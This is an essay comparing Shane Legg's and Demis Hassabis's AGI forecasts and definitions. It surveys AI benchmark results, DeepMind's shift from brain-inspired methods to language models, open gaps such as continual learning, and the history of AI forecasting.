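Legg's minimal AGI differs from the Competent level in two ways. A typical person can't translate from Japanese, so minimal AGI doesn't require it, whereas the Competent level counts it as a task and compares the system with people who know both languages. But a single failure at something people can typically do rules out minimal AGI, while the Competent level covers only "most" tasks. A system with great strengths and a few strange weaknesses could therefore be Competent without being a minimal AGI.

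Morris and colleagues also chose not to propose an official set of tasks for the scale or say what share of them a system must pass, although they expected that share to be very high but below 100 percent. Google DeepMind has since started to fill this gap with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which lists the important aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match. *A Definition of AGI*, a competing proposal whose authors come from about 30 institutions, also tries to quantify the comparison with human cognition.

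### The Einstein test

Hassabis sets the strictest standard. In an early 2026 interview with Kantrowitz, reported by heise, he said AGI must have all the cognitive abilities people have, adding, "And I mean all." AI would have to come up with groundbreaking conjectures itself, as a new Einstein would, or produce art like a Picasso or a Mozart. Solving an equation or proving a conjecture wouldn't be enough.

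Hassabis has proposed a test for part of this, in which developers would train a model only on what people knew before one of Einstein's discoveries and see whether it could make the discovery itself. Reports differ on the year and the theory. According to 张's *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), Hassabis told the AI summit in New Delhi in February that the model's knowledge should stop at 1911 and that it should find general relativity, which Einstein presented in 1915. Kanchwala gives the same year and theory in an article on Hassabis's *Wall Street Journal* profile in October. But 虎嗅网's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026) gives 1901 and special relativity, which dates from 1905.

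Hassabis has probably used both examples, since 1901 is four years before special relativity and 1911 is four years before general relativity. The 1911 version has better support because it appears in accounts of two separate occasions. A model trained only on material up to 1901 would have to give up the idea that time passes at the same rate for everyone. If the training data ran to 1911, it would already include Einstein's papers on that point, but the model would still have to work out that gravity is a curving of space and time.

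Researchers have begun to try this, according to 张's summary of a report in the journal *Nature*. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on texts from before 1900 and described to it experiments that had puzzled physicists of the time. For the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But it didn't develop this idea, and it failed in most cases, even though Hla had also given it the thought experiment about a lift that led Einstein towards general relativity.

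Nick Levine and his colleagues trained a model on texts dated before 1930, but it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s because some of the texts had wrong dates or contained later material. A model trained on even a few pages about relativity could likewise pass the Einstein test without discovering anything.

Some people think today's kind of AI can't pass at all. In *LLMs can't jump*, Google DeepMind researcher Zahavy (2026) separates three steps in Einstein's work. Induction finds a general rule in many observations, deduction derives consequences from a rule, and abduction invents a new explanation, often from very little data. Zahavy argues that language models have no mechanism for abduction. 虎嗅网 similarly argues that a model learns what counts as reasonable from old texts, so it will keep their basic assumptions. But Einstein also learned physics from old texts, so this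 can't be the whole explanation.

Failures on the Einstein test so far are weak evidence about the best models. Spektrum's *Grenzen des maschinellen Entdeckens* treats relativity as a hard test for models trained only on historical knowledge, and such models are hard to train well. Far less text survives from before 1911 than today's leading models learn from, so a model may fail because it had too little training data. Passing would not prove that a system had all the human abilities Hassabis requires, because the test checks for only one rare ability. A system might discover general relativity and still be unable to learn a new job.

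### The forecasts on one scale

The forecasts can be compared using the levels defined by Morris and colleagues. They placed Legg's definition and the one in OpenAI's charter on the scale themselves, and Google DeepMind's 2025 plan states its own level. The other placements in the table are judgments based on each definition's wording.

| Bar | Nearest level | Latest forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg's minimal AGI | Competent | 65% before 2028 |
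| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | Expert | Median 2050, if it happens this century |
| Google DeepMind's 2025 plan | Exceptional | Plausible by 2030 |
| OpenAI's charter | Exceptional | None: Brockman's announcement named no definition |
| Amodei's powerful AI | Exceptional or higher | As early as 2027 |
| Legg's full AGI | Between Exceptional and Superhuman | 2031 to 2034, as of December 2025 |
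| Hassabis's AGI | Between Exceptional and Superhuman | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

Full AGI is a higher standard than the Exceptional level because one physicist in a hundred is at the 99th percentile, and very few of those discover anything like general relativity. According to Kanchwala, Amodei predicted in January 2025 that AI would become "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two or three years, which is close to the Exceptional level. His later comparison with Nobel Prize winners sets a higher standard.

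Different definitions of AGI could explain the whole gap between Legg's and Hassabis's forecasts in December 2025. Legg gave an even chance of minimal AGI by the end of 2028. Hassabis said AGI was five to ten years away, which puts the midpoint in mid-2033, four and a half years later. But Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. Counting from the end of 2028, the midpoint of that range is also mid-2033.

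By November 2026 this adjustment no longer reconciled the two forecasts. Legg's 65 percent chance of minimal AGI before 2028, spread evenly over the remaining months, implies an even chance by about August 2027. Adding three to six years gives August 2030 to August 2033, with a midpoint of February 2032. The midpoint of Hassabis's latest range is April 2029, which is 20 months later than Legg's date without the adjustment and almost three years earlier with it.

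So either the founders now disagree about when full AGI will arrive, or Legg no longer thinks it will take three to six years after minimal AGI. For their dates to match, full AGI would have to follow minimal AGI in about 20 months. Legg may well have shortened the gap, since minimal AGI systems could help with the research, but his new figure was only for minimal AGI.

Differences in definition explain even less of the other disagreements. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median about 20 years later than Hassabis's date. Apart from its conditions about price and general agreement, the panel's definition requires less ability than his, so the gap is a real disagreement about the speed of progress. Amodei and Legg also differ by several years about a similar level of ability, although Amodei's 2027 is the early end of a range.

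The dispute about GPT-6 Astra is also about more than words. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. If Brockman meant AGI as his company's charter defines it, he was claiming more than minimal AGI. Legg thinks no system has reached even minimal AGI, so the two would disagree about what Astra can do. If Brockman meant something lower, they might not disagree.

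### AI in late 2026

AI is strongest in mathematics. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reported that over ten days in November 2026, AI systems helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. A computer has checked the proof. In the same period, AI contributed to proofs separating major classes of algebraic problems by how hard they are to compute, and a 16-year-old used a system running from her laptop to solve some problems in combinatorics.

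Judged by results alone, proving the Riemann hypothesis is beyond the Exceptional level, because generations of the best mathematicians had failed to do it. But VentureBeat notes that human researchers set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. The problem itself also came from a human, Bernhard Riemann, who posed it in 1859. Hassabis had said in January that proving a conjecture wouldn't be enough, so the proof doesn't meet his bar. A candidate theory of quantum gravity, which AI also helped produce in those ten days, is closer to what he asked for, if it is right and its central idea came from the AI.

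AI is also very good at exams. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 very hard questions from many academic subjects. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2 percent in September with tools, and in November Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. No single person knows enough to come close. When Fry asked Legg about defining AGI by such an exam, Legg answered that a system might pass a fixed set of tasks and still fail at basic things almost anybody can do.

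The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark is a better test of generality. It puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and the system has to work out how each one works and what the goal is. This resembles Legg and Hutter's idea of measuring success across many environments, but ARC-AGI-3 uses a small, fixed selection. According to AGI Society, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels.

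Astra scored 62.7 percent overall with the standard software for connecting it to the games, and 99.9 percent with software that kept its reasoning from one request to the next. The 37-point difference suggests that the model could solve nearly all the games if it kept its earlier reasoning. That result is impressive, but it concerns memory within a game and doesn't show that the model could learn a job over several months, which is the kind of learning Legg had said models were bad at.

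Results for long tasks are also less conclusive than they look. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published on 20 November, METR reported that the best public models succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. This task length, called the "time horizon", was doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested, so they are at least Competent in these areas. But minimal AGI rules out surprising failures, and most employers would be surprised if an employee failed at half of their assignments.

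AI does worst at practical work on a computer. Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which tests research-level mathematics. It scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which tests office-style tasks.

These percentages don't translate directly into levels, because a score means little without knowing how people do on the same tasks. A score of 41 percent could be above or below that of the median office worker. Even so, that score is hard to reconcile with the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which requires systems that work very independently and outperform people at most economically valuable work. Legg therefore seems right that Astra falls short of that definition.

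AI may have reached the Competent level, since the definition allows for gaps and models beat the median skilled adult at many tasks. The main doubt is whether they can learn new skills well enough. They probably fall short of minimal AGI. In September the DeepMind Institute's directors wrote that systems still failed at some basic tasks, as Constantin reported. A single such task is enough to fail Legg's test, and his testers would probably find one without needing months.

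AGI means one system that can do everything on the list, so adding up the achievements of different models would also be misleading. OpenAI's solution to the fluid flow problem counts only for the internal model that produced it, which was more capable than Astra. Astra only helped put the proof into a form that a computer could check.

### Do the forecasters move the bar?

Because these definitions are so flexible, readers may suspect that forecasters use them to avoid being wrong. A forecaster who predicted AGI by a certain date can loosen the definition as the date approaches and announce success, while one who keeps saying that AGI is a few years away can tighten it whenever a new model meets it. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term's meaning "has slipped" from the time when only technical papers used it.

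Legg's record offers some evidence for this, because he has put his name to four different thresholds for AGI. In 2023 he and his colleagues placed his own definition at the Competent level. In April 2025 he co-wrote a blog post that described AGI as at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks and, on the same day, a plan to prepare for Exceptional AGI. In September 2026 he signed an essay under which AGI must have all the capabilities of the human brain, and two months later he gave a forecast for minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrives in 2027 and full AGI in 2032, he could correctly say between those dates either that AGI has arrived or that it hasn't.

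His defenders can point out that he and Hassabis stated demanding criteria before AI came close to meeting them. The dates partly bear this out:

| Criterion | Published by | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter's measure | 2005 in brief, 2007 in full | Where human level lies |
| Five levels of AGI | 2023 | Which tasks, and how many a system must pass |
| Legg's two-stage test | December 2025 | The list of tasks |
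| Hassabis's "all" abilities, including a new Einstein's | January 2026 | How to test most of them |
| Einstein test | February 2026 | The year and the theory |

Only Legg and Hutter's measure is older than Legg's 2009 blog post. They had described it in earlier work, including the short paper *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*. But the measure sets no threshold for human level, so it can't be used to judge whether a forecast of "roughly human level" AI has come true. Legg admitted to Fry that it was perhaps a mistake not to have defined AGI when he proposed the term. The criteria that could be used to judge the forecast came at least 14 years after his blog post, when he already knew what language models could do, so nobody can rule out that he adjusted them to fit his forecast date.

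The narrower charge that the founders raised the bar in 2026 to exclude the newest systems is wrong, because their criteria are older than that. Ten months before AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, Hassabis said that proving a conjecture wouldn't be enough. Legg's requirement that a system have no gaps goes back at least to 2023, when he and his co-authors wrote that one can rule out a level of AGI by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. The thresholds for their top levels haven't changed either. Morris and colleagues later renamed level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional", but it still starts at the 99th percentile.

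In 2011, Legg told Kruel that human-level AI would be within five years once a machine could learn a very wide range of games and transfer its understanding between them. ARC-AGI-3 tests something very similar to the learning part of this milestone, and Astra nearly completed it in September 2026. By that standard, human-level AI should arrive by about 2031. Legg raised his estimate two months after Astra's result, which is consistent with his still believing in the milestone.

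His incentives also conflict. If he had agreed in September that AGI had arrived, he could have claimed that his 1999 prediction had come true early, but he called it premature. That counts somewhat in favor of his honesty, but Astra is OpenAI's, and as a Google employee he had little reason to credit a competitor with achieving AGI. His judgment will be easier to assess if one of Google's own models comes close to meeting the standard.

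Hassabis's standard makes his forecast harder to refute. It requires all human abilities, and there will always be some that nobody has tested. Even a model that discovered general relativity could fall short in painting or music. In late 2029, he could therefore say that AGI had not quite arrived without explaining which part was missing. The benefit to him is limited, because the same standard makes the forecast hard to confirm and an early success hard to claim.

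Legg's latest forecast is easier to check than any he made before 2025. It includes a probability, a deadline of 31 December 2027, a named threshold for AGI and a procedure for testing whether it has been met. It still lacks a list of tasks and a group of testers from outside Google, but there is time to agree on both before the deadline.

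## Whether new breakthroughs are needed

Forecasters who define AGI the same way can still disagree about what it will take to build it. Hassabis suspects that it needs one or two more major discoveries. Others expect today's methods to be enough, given more computing power and AI systems that do research. DeepMind's history is relevant to this dispute because the company has changed its approach to building AGI since it started, yet Hassabis says his forecast date hasn't really changed.

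### The plan to learn from the brain

Hassabis explained the original route in *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010), a Kurzweil Library interview given two days before his talk at the Singularity Summit that August. He said it would be "crazy to ignore the brain as a blueprint". He wanted to find the brain's algorithms, the methods it uses to solve problems, and didn't mind if a computer carried them out in a completely different way. He thought projects that tried to reproduce the brain's wiring were at least 50 years from AGI. In the talk, according to Hodson, he compared these projects to trying to understand Microsoft Excel by studying a computer's transistors.

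He especially wanted to know how the brain gets from perceptions to concepts. No good machine-learning method could get from images to concepts such as what a city is or how heavy something is. His doctoral research was on memory and imagination, and one of his papers showed that people with amnesia also have trouble imagining new experiences, which suggested a link between remembering and creating mental images. But Hodson notes that Australian researchers questioned the doctoral findings in 2018, so the science behind the blueprint was not settled.

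*Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, July 2017) contains the fullest version of the plan. It argues that there are a vast number of possible designs for an intelligent machine, that probably very few of them work, and that the brain is the only proof that any do. Neuroscience could therefore suggest new algorithms and help researchers decide which existing ones to persist with. If an algorithm performs disappointingly but turns out to be central to brain function, more engineering will probably make it work.

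They described artificial counterparts to several of the brain's systems, including attention, memory for single events, working memory, and the ability to learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. DeepMind had trained many of these counterparts by reinforcement learning in games. They listed as future goals an intuitive grasp of the physical world, learning from a handful of examples, transferring knowledge to new situations, and planning by imagining what might happen. They thought that perhaps the hardest challenge was to build an agent that could plan at several levels and be truly creative.

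They wrote, however, that from an engineering perspective "what works is ultimately all that matters." They weren't committed to imitating the brain for its own sake, which left DeepMind free to change course.

### Experience replay

The best example of the plan in practice is the deep Q-network, or DQN, the program that learned Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to estimate a quantity called Q(*s*, *a*). This is the total future reward the program can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and plays as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. After each move, the program works out a better estimate:

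target = *r* + γ × (highest Q available in the next situation)

*r* is the reward the program has just received, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives future rewards less weight. The program then adjusts the network to bring its old estimate closer to the target. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the program moves its paddle left, scores nothing, and reaches a position where it values the best action at 10. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the program had valued the move at 5, it now raises that value towards 9. Over many repetitions, these updates spread credit from the moment a point is scored back to the earlier moves that made it possible.

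The method works badly if the program learns from each frame in order, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and teach the network almost the same thing. The program's current behavior also determines what it sees next. Mnih and colleagues gave the example of a program that rates moving left as the best action and so collects experience mostly from the left side of the screen. If its ratings change to favor moving right, its experience suddenly comes mostly from the right. The estimates can get stuck in a bad state or grow without limit.

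Experience replay prevents most of this by mixing old and new experience:

1. The program stores each step (the situation, its action, the reward and the next situation) in a memory that holds the latest one million.
2. It draws 32 stored steps at random.
3. It calculates a target for each and adjusts the network.
4. It makes its next move, usually the one with the highest Q but sometimes a random one, and starts again.

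The random draw breaks up the runs of similar frames and lets the program reuse each experience. A stored step stays in memory for a million steps and has a 32 in a million chance of selection at each one, so the program uses it about 32 times on average before overwriting it.

In 2013 the program beat all earlier methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. A later version played 49 games and beat earlier methods on 43. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reported that switching off replay caused "a severe deterioration in performance". In the paper DeepMind published in *Nature* that week, the average score at *Breakout* was about 317 with replay and 10 without it.

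Brains seem to do something similar. When a rat runs through a maze, cells in its hippocampus fire in a sequence that depends on where it is, and they repeat that sequence while it rests. Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick (2017) noted in *AI and Neuroscience* that rats later perform worse at the same task if experimenters interfere with this replay.

One theory of why replay helps is that intelligent animals need two learning systems. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?*, illustrated it with an animal that meets a lion at a watering hole. The animal needs to learn to avoid the place after one encounter. But its neocortex stores general knowledge in connections that many memories share, so a large, sudden change could damage what it knows about less dangerous animals. On this theory, the hippocampus records the encounter at once and replays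 it later among other memories, so the neocortex can learn from it gradually. In DQN, the network corresponds to the neocortex, and Hassabis and colleagues called the memory of a million steps "a very primitive hippocampus".

They also wrote that theories of the brain had "directly inspired" replay, but the claim is only partly convincing. In 2013 Mnih and colleagues justified replay on engineering grounds and credited earlier work. The computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had combined replay with a simple neural network in the early 1990s, before psychologists published the theory of two learning systems in 1995. Still, Hassabis had talked about replay during sleep at the 2010 summit, three years before DQN. Neuroscience most likely drew DeepMind's attention to an old technique that few others were using, which is a real contribution but a smaller one than supplying a new algorithm.

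### How language models took over

DeepMind's original business plan gave language a minor role. It listed the idea "that language is intelligence expressed" among mistaken but influential hypotheses, according to an excerpt in UX Magazine from *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis. Hassabis used to ask himself how much someone who had read all of Wikipedia would know. He thought they would know quite a lot, but probably not that a dropped glass will smash or what it feels like to lift one. He believed a machine would have to act in the real world or a simulated one to learn such things.

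DeepMind's early language research followed from this. In 2017 its researchers placed an agent in simulated rooms and rewarded it for finding objects described in written instructions, so that it would learn words by using them. That June, other Google researchers published the transformer. Five weeks later, Hassabis and colleagues published their plan, in which they discussed attention and machine translation but not text prediction as a way of acquiring general knowledge. As late as 2020, Branwen wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis* that DeepMind seemed to expect that AGI would require researchers to invent something like a mammal's brain, module by module.

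OpenAI's GPT-3 had just shown how much a model could learn from text alone. In December 2021 DeepMind published a large language model called Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Gopher beat the best earlier results on about four fifths of the tasks its developers could compare. Greater size helped most with reading comprehension and fact-checking, and less with logic and mathematics.

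DeepMind's main contribution to scaling came three months later. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the company trained more than 400 models to find out how a developer should divide a fixed budget of computing between a bigger model and more text. The computing a training run needs is roughly

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. OpenAI researchers had concluded in 2020 that someone with ten times the computing should make the model about 5.5 times bigger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by √10, or about 3.2 times each.

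By this rule Gopher was much too big for the text it had learned from. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many parameters and more than four times as much text:

| | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Computing (6*ND*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 |

Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on a broad exam of 57 subjects, about seven points more than Gopher, after training with nearly the same amount of computing. It also took less computing to run. But the finding made the supply of text a more serious limit, since 100 times the training computing now called for ten times the text instead of about three times.

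In September 2022 DeepMind presented Sparrow, a chatbot built on Chinchilla. People compared Sparrow's answers and checked them against a list of rules. DeepMind used their judgments, instead of a game score, as the reward for reinforcement learning. Sparrow never became a product. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Hassabis called the situation "wartime", according to *Book Review*, a review of Mallaby's biography. Google DeepMind released the first Gemini models in December 2023.

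Hassabis told Mallaby that he had misjudged how much language by itself reveals about the physical world. He pointed out that developers hire people to give models feedback, and that models learn from these people's direct experience of the world. Feedback can't be the main explanation, because GPT-3 already contained a great deal of knowledge before OpenAI trained its models this way. More likely, the training text itself contained the information, because people who had experienced the physical world wrote it.

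Hassabis also wrongly thought that human life was too varied for any collection of text to capture. He would have expected a model trained on the roughly fourteen trillion words on the internet to be "pathetic", and was surprised that so few words were enough to cover most of what people do. He took this as a measure of how many human experiences are possible, which doesn't follow, because a model can combine what it has read in ways that nobody has written down. His surprise shows that he didn't base the date he forecast in 2010 on learning from the internet.

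### What became of the plan

Language models took over some parts of the plan and made others unnecessary.

| Part of the plan | DeepMind's early version | Status in leading language models |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from reward | DQN, AlphaGo | In use, after training on text |
| Searching ahead | AlphaGo's look-ahead | In use, when a model reasons before answering |
| Attention | A network that glanced at one part of an image at a time | In use, as the transformer's central operation |
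| Learning from few examples, and transfer | Networks that reused what they had learned in another game | Largely present, without a special mechanism |
| Working memory | A network that read from and wrote to a separate memory | The context window does most of this job |
| Games as the main source of knowledge | Atari, Go | Text took their place |
| Learning new tasks without forgetting | A method that protects important connections | Missing |
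| Lasting memory of single events | Experience replay and similar stores | Missing |
| Planning with a learned world model | Early video simulators | At an early stage |

Search is an idea from game-playing systems that carried over to language models. Go has about 10^170 possible positions, too many to check, so AlphaGo learned which moves were plausible and looked ahead only along those. A language model can likewise propose plausible steps in an argument, then use extra computation to explore several before it answers. Hassabis and Manyika (2026) mention in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* that Gemini Deep Think, which works this way, reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

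Attention is a weaker example of neuroscience contributing to AI. Hassabis and colleagues traced it to the way primates shift their gaze between objects. For each token, a transformer assigns a weight to every earlier token and uses more information from those with higher weights. But the transformer's designers adapted this method from machine translation, where programs used it to find the relevant words in the original sentence.

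Developers stopped using experience replay because they no longer needed it. A language model's training text is all available from the start, so developers can shuffle it, which mixes different examples together as DQN's random draws did. The problem that replay addressed returns only when a model has to learn after training, from experience that arrives in order. DQN didn't solve that either, because its network stopped changing and its replay memory was no longer useful once training ended.

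### Work on the missing parts

In early 2026 Hassabis still listed continual learning, memory, reasoning, consistency and the creativity to ask important questions among the gaps in language models. In 2025 he had also named long-term planning and models of the physical world. Researchers have made progress on all of these, though some of it is still small in scale.

Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT (2025) worked on continual learning with SEAL, a system in which a language model writes study notes on each new passage it reads and then trains on them. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for notes that later help it answer questions correctly without the passage in view. It answered 47 percent of such questions correctly, against 33.5 percent when it trained on the passage alone. But as it trained on one passage after another, it got worse at questions about the earlier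 ones. Hassabis and colleagues had described the same forgetting in 2017.

In November 2025, Google researchers took a different approach and built a model called Hope, in which some parts change quickly and others slowly, much as in the theory of the hippocampus and neocortex. It predicted text better than a standard transformer of the same size. But the models compared had at most 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than Gopher, and predicting text better doesn't show that a model can learn a job over several months.

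The memory in Titans, an earlier Google design, is a small network that keeps changing as the model reads and stores more when the text is surprising. Its developers reported that it could find a planted fact in more than two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words. A person who hears and reads 20,000 words a day would take 75 days to get through that much. Many jobs take a new employee longer than that to learn, and they require acquiring skills as well as recalling facts.

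Long-term planning has improved fastest. If the time horizon that METR measured at 27 hours in November 2026 keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, around the end of September 2028. That is just before the start of Hassabis's latest range. However, the horizon is based on tasks that models complete only half the time, and most of them involve software.

World models are closest to what Hassabis imagined in 2010. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from August 2025, turns a written description into a scene that a person or an agent can move around in and that stays consistent for a few minutes. A month later, Danijar Hafner and colleagues at the company presented Dreamer 4, which learned a simulation of the game *Minecraft* from recordings and then practised by reinforcement learning entirely inside that simulation. Obtaining diamonds in the game takes more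 than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 was the first agent to do it without practising in the game itself. This is the planning by imagination proposed in the 2017 plan, but it isn't yet reliable, as Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds in only 0.7 percent of attempts.

### Scaling, discovery and automated research

Hassabis is less certain than the phrase "one or two breakthroughs" suggests. With Manyika, he called it "an open empirical question" whether scaling is enough, and said he wouldn't be surprised if AGI still needed a small number of advances as important as transformers or deep reinforcement learning. In December 2025 he had said that scaled-up versions of current systems might make up an entire AGI system. Google DeepMind is therefore pursuing both scaling and new methods.

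His best evidence is how long continual learning has remained unsolved. If the computing used in the largest training runs has grown fourfold a year since 2017, it has increased by a factor of 4^9, or about 260,000, yet models still don't learn lastingly from their work. This is because developers usually stop changing a model's connections before they release it, and extra training before release doesn't enable the model to keep learning afterwards.

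The best evidence for scaling is the later progress on the other items on the 2017 list. Hassabis and colleagues thought neuroscience would become "increasingly indispensable" for learning from few examples, transferring knowledge and understanding the physical world. GPT-3 learned new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed a mechanism for it. Hassabis says that Google's video model Veo 3 learned some intuitive physics, such as how liquids flow, from videos alone. He had once thought a machine would need to act in the world to learn such things.

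His more recent doubts also became outdated quickly. In the interview with Manyika, he said that language models couldn't, for example, learn a new game. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had nearly completed ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, with the help of software that kept the model's earlier reasoning.

That result suggests a way to do without continual learning. A model could keep notes on its work and reread them, and developers could retrain it every few weeks. This might be enough for many office jobs. But a person who had to reread a diary every morning would know the facts of a job without getting much better at it, and the diary would soon be too long to read. Whether notes are enough probably depends on the definition of AGI. They could help a model reach Legg's minimal AGI, but Hassabis also requires scientific creativity, which better notes wouldn't supply.

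Some people who expect current methods to succeed think AGI needs no new ideas. Others think it needs new ideas but expect AI systems to find them soon. The second view is compatible with Hassabis's, and his latest forecast may even depend on it.

A rough calculation shows why. Hassabis gave two examples of breakthroughs on the required scale, deep reinforcement learning and the transformer. Both came in the 16 years after DeepMind's founding, which is one every eight years. If such discoveries happen at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next three years is

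1 − e^(−3/8) ≈ 31%

and the chance of at least two is about 5 percent. Neither fits well with expecting AGI in two to three years. If research now moves five times as fast, the chances rise to 85 and 56 percent.

Two examples are a small sample, and counting smaller advances would give a higher rate. Researchers may also be partway to the next breakthrough. But anyone who thinks AGI needs one or two more discoveries and will probably arrive by late 2029 has to believe that discoveries are coming faster than they used to. The most obvious reason to believe this is that AI systems can do research.

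But continual learning is harder for these systems to study than mathematics, because nobody can check the results immediately. Testing whether a model can learn a job over six months may take six months, however many AI researchers work on the problem. Tests on simpler tasks are quicker but less conclusive. This delay is a good reason to doubt that automated research will speed up progress on every missing part equally.

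### Why the date hardly moved

Legg could keep his date when the approach changed because he had never based it on a particular one. He expected growing computing power to lead people to suitable algorithms, whatever those turned out to be.

Finding a good method still mattered because it made the latest dates on his curve less likely. He allowed for this by keeping his estimate at 50 percent as the years passed.

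The same explanation fits Hassabis less well. In 2010 he thought copying the brain's wiring would take at least 50 years, while the founders, by his account, expected their own project to take about 20. So his forecast depended heavily on the route taken. If he still expected AGI in about 2030 after language models had surprised him, something else must have gone worse than he expected.

Continual learning probably does need a new breakthrough. In 2017 Hassabis and colleagues described a method that slows down changes to the connections most important for earlier tasks. They wrote that it allowed networks "to support continual learning at large scale". Nine years later, Hassabis still listed continual learning among the abilities AI lacked, although language models had given AI broad knowledge sooner than he expected.

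These surprises would only have to cancel out roughly, since his ranges were usually several years wide. But he never published dates for the separate parts of the plan, so nobody can check whether the gains and delays were about equal.

In 2026 he moved the date earlier, partly because he was growing more confident in the new route. If the next few attempts at continual learning fail, he will have a specific reason to move it later.

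## What the consistency shows

Legg settled on 2028 before anyone had built a large language model, and he kept the date after language models had replaced most of DeepMind's original plan. Fry meant it as praise when she called him "incredibly consistent", but a forecaster can repeat a date for seventeen years for several reasons, and only some of them make the date more believable. Legg's reasoning may have been sound, or his range may have been so wide that little evidence could contradict it. He may have grown attached to a date he had published. Or people may notice him only because, of all the early forecasters, he now looks right. DeepMind has also had a commercial interest in AGI seeming close, although Legg started forecasting human-level AI for the 2020s a decade before the company existed.

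### The twenty-year habit

Forecasters have long tended to put AI about twenty years away. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions going back to the 1950s, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong recorded each date as a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. Experts' dates were often fifty years apart. Forecasters most often put AI 16 to 25 years away, as they did in 21 of the 62 predictions labelled as expert and 13 of the other 33.

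Legg's 2009 mean (19 years ahead) and the even-chance date he gave Kruel in 2011 (17 years ahead) both fall in this cluster. The cynical explanation is that researchers prefer dates about twenty years away because such dates make their work seem important and nobody can soon prove them wrong. Armstrong and Sotala considered their evidence for this preference weak. They found no evidence for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check came within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy.

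They had expected experts to do badly. People learn to make good judgments when they make many similar ones and soon find out whether they were right, but nobody forecasting AGI has had that kind of feedback.

Their best-known finding was that experts and non-experts make much the same predictions. It reappears in Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, but it rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public dataset had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how each person arrived at a date, and had read the entry "expert authority" as meaning that the person was an expert. Kurzweil and four others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong recounted the predictions by the forecaster's field:

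| Forecasters | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

So a forecaster's field matters, and the cluster is strongest among AGI researchers like Legg. They may know something that others don't, but people who expect AGI within their careers are also more likely to choose to work on it. The table can't separate these explanations, and its groups are small.

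Armstrong and Sotala also found that the 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like all the others, and suggested that newer ones probably shared their flaws. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* rejects this inference. Suppose that in 1985, 1995 and 2005, one person said AI was ten years away, another said twenty and a third said thirty. By 2012, two of the ten-year forecasts and one of the twenty-year forecasts had failed, but none of the thirty-year forecasts had. Failed forecasts should therefore be shorter than the rest even if the way people forecast never changes. If the failed forecasts look like the rest, newer forecasts must differ from older ones.

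The dataset is also narrower than its size suggests. AI Impacts removed duplicates and other unsuitable entries and added a few missing ones, which left 65 predictions. Muehlhauser (2016) found that about 70 percent of these came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and the people Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Legg is in the last group, so any cluster he is compared with in this dataset partly reflects his own forecasts.

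### A date that didn't recede

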